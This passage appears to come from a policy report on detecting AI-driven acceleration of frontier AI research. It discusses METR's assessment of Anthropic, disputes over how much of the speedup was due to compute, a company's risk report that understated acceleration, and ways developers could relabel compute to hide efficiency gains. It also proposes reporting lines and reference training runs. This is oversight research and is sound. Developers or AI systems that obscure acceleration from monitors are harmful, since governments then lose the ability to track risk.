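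The newer internal models continue the steeper trend, which makes a lasting change in pace more plausible. With public models alone, thezvi notes, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The increase from 1.7x to 1.9x does not show that progress sped up again during 2026, because both figures lie well inside METR's interval.

This is a real example of the delay problem described earlier, which a government faces when it relies on public scores. A monitor that waited for releases would have missed the three models that most strengthened the case for a speedup.

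### Whether AI caused the speedup

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Outside analysts usually cannot reach this conclusion, but METR saw the company's own figures. If those figures are complete, better methods and data must account for most of the speedup, although longer reasoning during tests could also contribute. In the earlier worked example, the logarithmic rate of algorithmic improvement must rise about 3.5-fold for capability growth to double without faster compute growth.

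It is much less certain how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of it in October 2026. If Anthropic's pace had exactly doubled, then without AI's contribution it would have been 1.2 times the old pace. The guess applies only to the latest pace, not to the whole year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

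In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI help had led them to try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speedup. METR heard that AI mostly assists human researchers and does not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

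Running more experiments normally requires more chips. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR's attribution misses this. In its public summary, METR rules out faster scaling of training compute, but not faster growth in experiment compute or in the inference compute used to run AI researchers. It says only that it saw no significant limit on experiment compute for the next twelve months. Tadepalli responds that Anthropic can avoid such a limit by using more compute for research.

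His calculation uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

In this model, the benefit of one more unit of compute is proportional to (labour / compute)^0.55, so each unit of compute becomes more useful if AI doubles the effective amount of labour. If the price of compute and the value of progress stay constant, a company gains most by doubling its research compute as well, which doubles progress. On a logarithmic scale, AI labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%.

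Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to the extra research compute, leaving 20% for the other causes METR allowed for. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives these shares.

His result depends on how expensive additional compute becomes. A company may have to pay more for each extra batch of chips, or take them away from training and customers. AI could account for 80% of the gain if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. In that case, a 1% increase in labour would justify only a 0.29% increase in compute, and the calculation gives

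0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.29) = 0.81.

Compute would then account for the other 19%, and hiring and other causes for none. If extra labour helps little without more experiments, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost of compute rises fourfold with every doubling. The interviews give some support for that assumption. One researcher reported being limited by ideas and compute, but no longer by code.

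AI's share of the gain also depends on the exponents. With a labour exponent of 0.9, that share would be 90%, even if compute rose in proportion. Tadepalli objects that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute, which suggests a smaller exponent. With a labour exponent of one-third, as in the earlier illustration based on spending shares, AI would account for only 27% of the acceleration after the same 80% adjustment.

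But Tadepalli's argument gives a reason to expect faster growth in research compute without showing that it happened. Because of diminishing returns, experiment compute has to grow just to keep progress steady, so it can explain a speedup only if it began to grow faster. METR examined experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, so it may have seen data showing whether it did, but the public text does not include them.

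The two attributions could also both be right. If Anthropic bought more research compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, neither the extra compute nor the speedup would have occurred without AI, so a causal estimate could credit AI with the whole speedup. But preventing Anthropic from increasing its research compute would still have removed part of the speedup. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would be more useful than one might infer from METR's 80% figure.

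Internal inference compute is different because it runs the AI agents that do research. If Anthropic runs ten times as many agents on ten times as many chips, the extra work is due to AI in METR's terms but due to hardware in an account of inputs. METR saw spending on AI agents over time, but no figure was published, so outsiders can't tell how much of the AI contribution came from better agents and how much from more agents.

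### Anthropic's replies and its safety threshold

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded the day METR published its assessment. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, although it was hard to say by how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

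McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method, but a weaker one for withholding a ratio, such as the growth of experiment compute this year compared with last year. Competitors could not rebuild a method from such a ratio, though they could still learn something about Anthropic's priorities.

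METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The hidden evidence does not necessarily strengthen the case. thezvi takes METR to imply that it does, but METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

In the same statement, McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out the safety measures Anthropic intends to take as its models become more capable. It is unclear whether Anthropic has published the analysis, but the company has given its conclusion about the policy in a filing to investors.

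*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions of the relevant threshold. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, the speedup must be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full report. From the public version, she concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

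METR's doubling does not correspond exactly to the first condition because the baselines differ. METR uses the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a pace 25% above METR's baseline, METR's doubling would be only a 1.6x increase under the policy. Tadepalli's objection bears on the second condition, although the word "plausibly" sets a low standard of proof.

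Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it addressed the threshold in its prospectus (S-1). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two successive amendments. In the first, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, filed on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, a determination it based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

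A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress. The prospectus is fairly strong evidence of what Anthropic believes, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But that belief is partly a forecast, so the prospectus does not independently confirm METR's measurement.

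Anthropic's later safety measures could make the next year harder to interpret. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Capability might then rise more slowly for a while even if researchers kept finding better methods as fast as before.

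Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Evaluators with access to internal records could compare the number and quality of experiments before and after each wait. Two weeks is too short to affect a finished model, and researchers could keep using older models or save their ideas for later. Still, repeated waits might give better evidence of what a new model adds than asking staff afterwards.

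### Two risk reports and what METR found in them

METR had already reviewed the automated R&D section of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. The report argued that research automation by Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on evidence that was not public, including internal tests of AI research skills, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

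METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the case for it. It found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, an error that can noticeably change the result of a small survey.

METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation. AI could speed up research enough to create risks even while people still did essential parts of it. METR accepted the low-risk conclusion mainly because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field. It recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and indicators that would give earlier warning.

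By August, the disagreement was about the speedup itself. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a 1.97x speedup, and suggested that "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea than "less than two".

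The public wording was therefore literally consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so reporting only which side of the threshold an estimate falls on can mislead more than reporting the estimate itself.

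In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold came almost four months after 15 July and only five days after METR published the review.

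### How much the other internal indicators are worth

Anthropic publishes several other figures about AI's role in its research. They are easier to obtain than METR's data, but most do not measure how fast capabilities are growing.

The R&D Automation Index is the most relevant of them to AI R&D automation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. The index covers the whole research process and allows comparisons over time. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index measures the share of work AI leads, not the speed of research. AI could lead a quarter of the projects while people still did the parts that determined when the next model was ready. Todd has extrapolated from the index that AI will lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, which assumes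 that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work AI already leads.

Repeated tests on fixed tasks come next, since they measure results. In one, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. This is strong evidence that the models became better at optimising code, but it does not mean that Anthropic's actual training became 52 times as efficient, because engineers have usually already removed the obvious waste from code they depend on.

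Counts of code are even weaker evidence. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold rise in code output mentioned earlier almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity instead of quality. Kwa's inference that researchers became more than twice as productive therefore requires a further assumption about how the value of code falls as staff produce more of it.

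The largest productivity estimates came from staff polls, which are also the weakest evidence. Employees voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls. In October, those using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight, because staff put little effort into them and faster individual work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

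The polls do not necessarily contradict METR's estimate of 2x. Suppose software progress follows Greenblatt's formula and efficiency grew 3x a year before the speedup. With research compute fixed, AI would have to make labour nearly 10 times as productive to double the pace of capability growth. If efficiency had been growing 10x a year, a sixfold rise would be enough. But if Anthropic increased its research compute in step with labour, as Tadepalli argues, labour would need to be only 3.5 or 2.7 times as productive, respectively. If labour was really 12 times as productive, capability growth would then have sped up far more than METR found, so the polls are hard to reconcile with a proportional rise in compute in this model.

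An earlier staff estimate of 4x was already controversial. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines 4x to mean that Anthropic would value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post describes this as very unlikely. Employees answering a quick poll may have been thinking of something narrower, such as how long it takes to write a program.

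Such impressions can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. In METR's 2025 trial, software developers believed that AI tools had made them faster when they had worked more slowly. Because the tools have changed so much since then, the trial is much better evidence about bias in self-reports than about Anthropic's productivity in late 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described newer data on how AI speeds up developers. But the trial is still a good reason not to infer a company's pace from its staff's impressions, especially when the company makes the tool.

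Unlike Anthropic's, some of OpenAI's published measurements usefully include failures, such as the short research tasks that its models could not complete without help. Anthropic's figure for merged code doesn't show how often people had to correct the model or abandon its work. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of an AI researcher by March 2028, but that statement adds nothing to the measurements.

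OpenAI has also disclosed that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold, which is part of the information missing from METR's public text. But it has not published a before-and-after rate of capability growth like the one METR published for Anthropic. To test Tadepalli's explanation, an evaluator would need both kinds of data for the same company over the same period, along with the growth of its experiment compute.

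## How developers divide compute between final training, experiments, synthetic data and inference

Knowing how fast experiment compute has grown would do much to settle Tadepalli's dispute with METR, but developers rarely disclose it. The few spending totals available to outsiders, from leaks and share offerings, suggest that final training runs account for a small part of a developer's spending on research and development (R&D). The rest could therefore grow a great deal without changing the training compute figures used in most estimates of algorithmic progress.

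### Where one use ends and another begins

Developers use their chips for four main purposes: final training (including post-training), experiments (from tests in small models to rehearsals for the final run), generating synthetic data, and inference for customers or their own staff.

During reinforcement learning, which is part of final training, the model writes many attempts at a problem before each update to its weights. It generates these attempts the same way it answers customers, so a developer that classified compute by type of operation could count much of the run as inference. Classifying compute by purpose makes more sense, because the developer generates the attempts only to improve the model.

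Developers can train several models on the same synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 12 units of compute to generate practice problems, then trains three models on them. It could assign 4 units to each model, all 12 to the first, or 12 to each, which would count the same work three times. The developer could avoid this choice by reporting compute for data generation separately.

Failed runs are harder to classify. In its estimates for OpenAI, Epoch AI counts as final training only the run that directly produced the released version, and leaves out the "derisking" runs that prepare for it. By that rule, a large run that a developer abandons after two months is an experiment. If the developer instead restarts from a saved copy, the training that produced that copy contributed to the released model. Under a workable rule, a run would count as final training only if the released model was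 built on its parameters, and developers would report large abandoned runs separately.

AI agents that do research inside the company may use the same models and chips as paying customers, so monitors can't tell from total inference compute whether the developer gained customers or used more AI agents for research. Sorting by user does not help much, because one employee's coding agent may work on both a customer product and training code. To separate the two, the developer has to record which project the work was for.

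### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI based its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending on documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, Epoch combined the two into $5 billion of R&D compute.

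They then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that cost. They assumed its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of all three ranges give about $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion.

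OpenAI's final training runs cost roughly $500 million in total, or 10% of its R&D compute spending. Of its total compute spending, about 7% went to final runs, two-thirds to other R&D and just over a quarter to inference.

Epoch AI gave ranges for the inputs but not for the resulting split. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, that would be only 24% of the R&D total, so final runs were very probably a minority. The accounting assumption matters less, because if OpenAI was spreading research costs over three years instead of two, R&D compute would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would fall only to about 8%.

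The inference figure is less complete because it probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. The spending totals also include projections for the last quarter of 2024. But the main gap is that nobody outside OpenAI can divide the $4.5 billion of other R&D among experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

### What company filings add

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those totals with the estimated cost of training the models each company released, allowing one quarter between spending and release.

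| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Only the total spending for the two Chinese companies comes from their filings. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu converted operations into dollars:

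cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

For pre-training, Denain and Wu assumed that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed (their utilisation) and are priced at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With the chips they assumed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Cost estimates for reinforcement learning are less certain because generating text uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5% to 20% in the main text of their article, but 1% to 10% in the appendix.

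MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share would be 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low, because it excludes the cost of training the Hailuo models but keeps the research behind them in the total. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its R&D figure covers payments to outside compute suppliers but omits the hardware it owns.

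All these shares are in dollars, and shares of operations would differ. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because researchers wait between tests, fix errors and restart failed jobs. If final runs achieved 40% utilisation and everything else 20%, final runs that took 10% of spending would account for 18% of operations.

Followers might spend relatively less on experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and three companies are too few to test the idea. But the figures suggest that it is common for final training to get a low share of compute. A government would learn more from tracking one company's split over time than from comparing companies.

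Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to register shares for sale, gives a partial split of its compute spending. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and internal use.

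The same calculation gives at least $1.2 billion, about half the total, for the first half of 2025. Spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. The fivefold increase could have come from larger final training runs, more experiments, or more AI agents doing research. A reader of the prospectus therefore cannot rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, as METR could.

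Spending can also be a misleading measure of compute because the price of capacity varies by contract. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the previous six months. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that $5 billion of computing capacity came from short-term commitments, which Anthropic described as significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts. If short-term capacity cost twice as much per chip-hour, for example, the $9.9 billion would have bought only as much as $7.4 billion at multi-year contract prices. Using spending to measure compute would then overestimate the quarter's total by about a third.

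Outsiders also can't easily convert Anthropic's spending into computing operations. The company uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but hasn't published the proportions. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that it manages them as one pool and assigns capacity wherever it is most productive. Total spending would therefore not reveal a shift of chips from serving customers to research.

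### A hypothetical case with an unchanged final run

Suppose a developer doubles its compute in a year but trains its new model with the same amount as the old one. In this simplified case, compute for experiments includes the compute used to generate synthetic data.

| Use | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training | 30 | 30 | none |
| Experiments | 40 | 120 | 3x |
| Inference | 30 | 50 | 1.7x |
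| Total | 100 | 200 | 2x |

Outsiders test the new model and find that the old methods would have needed six times as much training compute to match it. Because the final run has not grown, they credit the whole gain to algorithms, which is correct in the accounting sense. But if efficiency had previously been growing 3x a year, they would also conclude that algorithmic progress had sped up, and they might suspect that AI had taken over some of the research.

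The extra experiments could explain the change without any help from AI. In Greenblatt's formula, research compute has an exponent of 0.45, so tripling experiment compute with the same staff makes software progress 3^0.45, or 1.64, times as fast. Efficiency growth would then rise from 3x a year to 3^1.64, or about 6x. Diminishing returns would reduce this effect, and a different exponent would change it, so the close match is only an illustration. GPT-5 is a partial real-world example, since Epoch AI estimates that it had a smaller final run but a larger research budget than GPT-4.5.

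Developers also need to report inference for customers separately from inference for AI agents doing research. Suppose 28 of the first year's 30 units went to customers and 2 went to agents. If the second year's 50 units were split into 30 for customers and 20 for agents, the developer used ten times as much compute to run AI researchers. If the split was 48 and 2, it used the same amount as before. Total inference is 50 units in both cases, but AI labour is a plausible cause of faster progress only in the first.

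### What a usable report would contain

A report that separated these possibilities would need about seven lines.

| Line | What the developer would count |
|---|---|
| Final training | Runs that produced a released or internally used model, including reinforcement learning |
| Large abandoned runs | Runs above a set size that led to no such model |
| Experiments | All other research and test runs |
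| Synthetic data | Generating and filtering training material, with a list of the models that used it |
| Customer inference | Paid and free use |
| Research inference | AI agents and assistants working on model development |
| Everything else | Other internal use, and idle chips |

The most practical unit is the chip-hour, broken down by chip type, because developers can record it directly and compare it with the usage on their cloud bills. For final training, they should also report the number of operations and the arithmetic format, so that analysts can calculate efficiency gains. Dollar figures would help economists estimate how labour and compute contribute to research, but should not replace physical quantities.

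Reports should be quarterly. In the earlier detection example, a doubling in the pace of capability growth took about seven months to show up clearly in public scores, so a government would have received two quarterly reports by then. If a final run spans two quarters, the developer should report the compute used in each quarter in that quarter's report and give the date the run ended.

The company that decides what rented chips compute should report them. Epoch AI lists both Anthropic and Google among SpaceX's tenants, so a report based on ownership would assign their work to SpaceX. Likewise, a training run that two companies share should appear once, under the company that controls it. Denain and Wu similarly count a base model only once when a developer also releases a further-trained version of it.

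Epoch AI points out that a developer may not control the chips that serve its customers through a partner's cloud, and so may be unable to move them into research. These arrangements also make it misleading to compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's inference spending directly. Anthropic pays for the capacity when cloud partners sell access to Claude, but the $1.8 billion reported for OpenAI's inference in 2024 probably leaves out Microsoft's equivalent costs.

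If AI research agents caused a software-led acceleration, compute for research inference would probably rise first, because a developer has to run the agents before they can find anything. Compute for experiments might rise next as the agents produced more ideas to test, while compute for final training might not grow at all. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company that had largely automated its research would use only 5–10% of its compute to run the AI researchers, compared with 35% for experiments and 20% for synthetic data. These figures are a forecast, not evidence of how any company works, but they suggest that monitors should watch how fast research inference grows even while its share is small.

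A rise in research inference would be an early warning, but it would be weak evidence because staff might only be using agents wastefully. A more efficient model could also do more research with the same compute, so research could increase without a rise in inference. And if human researchers had better ideas, algorithms could improve faster without any line of the report changing.

### Reclassification, secrecy and cost

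A developer could hide an acceleration in efficiency without changing its total compute. In the hypothetical case, it could relabel 30 of its 120 units of experimental compute as early stages of the final run. Final training would then appear to have doubled, from 30 to 60 units. Outsiders would divide the sixfold gain by two and conclude that efficiency grew 3x, as fast as before. A developer close to a legal threshold for training compute would have the opposite incentive, to move work out of final training into experiments or synthetic data.

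Fixed definitions would limit this. If a developer changed how it classified some work, it would also have to recalculate earlier quarters the same way, so that the change did not look like growth.

Auditors could check the labels against the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips. In the example, relabelled work is 15% of the total, so if an auditor picked 30 chip-hours at random and looked up the job behind each one, the chance of finding no relabelled work would be 0.85^30, or less than 1%. That assumes the auditor can recognise a wrong label, but some cases would be debatable, such as a rehearsal whose parameters the developer partly reused.

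Cloud bills are an independent check on the total. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs, about $17 billion, went to Microsoft. Epoch AI's figures imply a similar amount, because OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The two amounts may match partly by luck, because Microsoft may not have been OpenAI's only compute supplier and the payments may have covered more than compute.

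However, relabelling 30 units would not change any cloud bill. Bills can reveal chips that a developer left out of its report, but auditors need the job records to find work that it put in the wrong category. If a company owns its data centres, auditors would have to use purchase and electricity records instead of rental bills. A share offering does not remove the need for these checks. Anthropic's registration statement includes the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy, and the company was still revising it on 17 November, when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

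Developers could reasonably object that reporting the split would reveal their plans. Competitors might infer from a jump in final training compute that a new model was coming, or from a jump in synthetic data compute where to invest. A government could receive the full report in confidence and publish only yearly growth rates, after a delay. Even if competitors saw the full count of chip-hours, they could not tell from it which experiments had worked.

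Keeping these records also seems manageable for the largest developers. Anthropic treats compute as one shared resource, but its accounts already have to separate the cost of serving customers from R&D. It would also need to label jobs within R&D. This would be harder for a company like MiniMax, whose R&D compute cost $141 million over a year, so a government could exempt developers below a certain size.

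The government could also accept rounded figures for most lines. Rounding to the nearest 5% of total compute would still show experiments rising from 40% to 60% in the hypothetical case. But research inference, at 2% in the first year, would round to zero, and the government could not tell that it later grew tenfold. That line would need more precise figures from the start.

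## Reference training runs as a measure of a developer's algorithmic efficiency

A reference training run would directly measure how much a developer's methods had improved, which a quarterly report on compute use would not show. The developer trains a model to a fixed performance target with its best current methods, records the compute used, and repeats this at intervals. If reaching the target took 10^21 FLOP last year and takes 2.5 × 10^20 now, the methods have become four times as efficient. The government sees only the two amounts of compute, so the methods can stay secret.

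Because the target stays fixed, a developer that buys more chips and changes nothing else will report a gain of 1x. However, the result doesn't show whether people or AI systems found the better methods, or how many experiments that took.

### Earlier proposals

Nobody appears to have published a complete design for reference training runs, but several proposals come close. When OpenAI released its AlexNet study, it promised to keep a public record of the most efficient models, partly to inform policy, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins publicly tracking AI model efficiency*. That record would have compared the best available models rather than tracking one company's methods over time. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked researchers to state their training compute so that others could distinguish the effects of scale from those of new algorithms, but it set no common target.

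The nearest proposal is to report the yearly percentage fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance, by company or as an industry average. This is one of 14 metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. They warn that accurate figures could require companies to train models they would never use. They also point out that the metric doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data or larger runs, and doesn't measure the best performance a developer can reach.

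Their proposal does not specify which target to use, what data to allow or how large the runs should be. The design below specifies all three, using rules from public training contests.

### The nanoGPT speedrun as a working example

The nanoGPT speedrun already works much like a reference run, except that everyone can see the methods. *modded-nanogpt* defines the task as training a network to a validation loss of 3.28 or less on eight H100 chips. Validation loss is the loss on text kept out of training, here taken from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The target matches the loss of a well-known reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

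The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 81.2 seconds two years later, a 33-fold improvement. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes the 81.2-second record, which came from a small change to attention that let training stop 30 steps earlier and saved 0.6 seconds. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists some early improvements that were much larger.

| Change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speedup |
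|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate and rotary encoding | 45.0 | 31.4 | 1.43x |
| Muon, a new rule for adjusting parameters | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26x |
| Several changes to the network's design | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47x |
| Spreading Muon's extra work across the chips | 15.2 | 13.1 | 1.16x |
| Newer version of PyTorch, the software library | 13.1 | 12.0 | 1.09x |

The last two changes saved time mainly by using the chips better. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that such gains contributed about 1.1x over the whole contest and that nearly all the rest of the speedup came from doing fewer operations. But the two rows alone multiply to 1.27x, so the 1.1x estimate is probably too low unless later changes used the chips less efficiently. The split is rough because Gundlach relied on AI models to estimate the operations in each record.

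Changes to network design contributed more than any other kind of change in his classification. METR (2026) instead sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by where the ideas came from. Methods taken directly from papers and software libraries gave a 6.7x speedup, adapted methods 3.0x, and methods invented for the speedrun 1.6x. Four records credited AI agents alongside people, but METR could not tell how closely people had directed the agents or how many attempts had failed.

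Training time fell 15-fold in the first eight months but only about twofold in the next 14. The early drop came mostly from contributors adding methods that other researchers had already published. A company that began its reference runs with an outdated recipe would report a similar burst of progress. Gundlach avoids this by spreading the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6x a year.

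### Do small-run gains carry over?

The contest also has a track for models with 350 million parameters and a target loss of 2.92. Gundlach found similar total gains in both tracks, slightly larger for the small models. Most of the improvement in the larger track came in a single step, when contributors transferred methods from the smaller one. Tests on models with 1.5 billion parameters showed similar gains. Developers have since used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger Chinese models.

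This is good evidence that gains hold across a 12-fold range of model size, but much weaker evidence about frontier models. In 81 seconds, eight H100s can perform at most about 6.5 × 10^17 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, almost a billion times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said some of the winning changes probably won't scale.

Q Labs runs a different contest, in which entrants seek the lowest loss within a time limit. The contest has separate tracks for several compute budgets, and Q Labs reports that the approaches vary significantly with the budget. A reference run at a single scale would therefore favour the methods that work best at that scale.

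### Choosing the rules

A loss target suits small models because loss improves smoothly, whereas small models often score little better than chance on benchmarks. But benchmark scores are closer to what governments care about, and they reflect gains from better data that may not show up in loss on a fixed text. A sensible compromise is to use loss at every scale and add a benchmark score at the largest.

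The choice of training data can matter more than the choice of target. The speedrun holds the data fixed. If Gundlach includes better data and better use of it, the total gain since 2019 rises from about 30x to about 300x, or from 1.6x to 2.2x a year, although he warns that the extra factor is hard to interpret. Developers should therefore do the run on both a fixed public dataset and their own data. The difference between the two results would show roughly how much the data contributed.

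The run on the developer's own data needs a rule about distillation, which could otherwise make the run appear to need far less compute than it did. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project uses, to close such loopholes. For a reference run, that includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. Banning distillation would be simpler than counting the compute used to train the teacher model, which would dominate the total.

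FLOP are the best main unit because they don't depend on the chip, but they leave out savings from faster arithmetic formats and better use of the chips. METR's note on the speedrun cites estimates that the FLOP needed have fallen 1.6x to 1.7x a year since 2019, while training time, which also reflects those savings, fell about 2.5x a year. Reporting chip-hours alongside FLOP would capture these savings.

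Developers must also count compute the same way in each report. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, accepts approximations that change total compute by less than 5%. If a developer changed its approximations between reports one quarter apart, a true gain of 3x a year could appear as anything from 2.0x to 4.5x a year.

Half-yearly runs would reduce that problem and still give early warning. Suppose each compute figure, measured by repeated runs, has a standard error of 5%, and efficiency growth jumps from 3x to 9x a year. The half-yearly gain would rise from 1.7x to 3x, or by about 4.5 standard errors. In the earlier example, the resulting speedup took about 14 months to reach three standard errors in public scores.

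Real progress is less steady than this calculation assumes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. One fast half-year would give a government reason to ask questions, but it would not prove a lasting change.

Post-training needs its own reference run. The developer could start from a fixed open-weight model and report the compute its current methods need to reach a set score, including the compute spent generating and grading practice attempts. Chan and colleagues suggest concentrating on post-training to save money. The test should also limit how much compute the finished model may use to answer. Similarly, the *Record submissions* page for OpenAI's 2026 training contest sets a ten-minute limit for training and a separate ten-minute limit for evaluation, so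 entrants can't exceed the training limit by moving work into the test.

### A hypothetical report at two scales

Suppose a developer reports these results, measured one year apart on the same public data.

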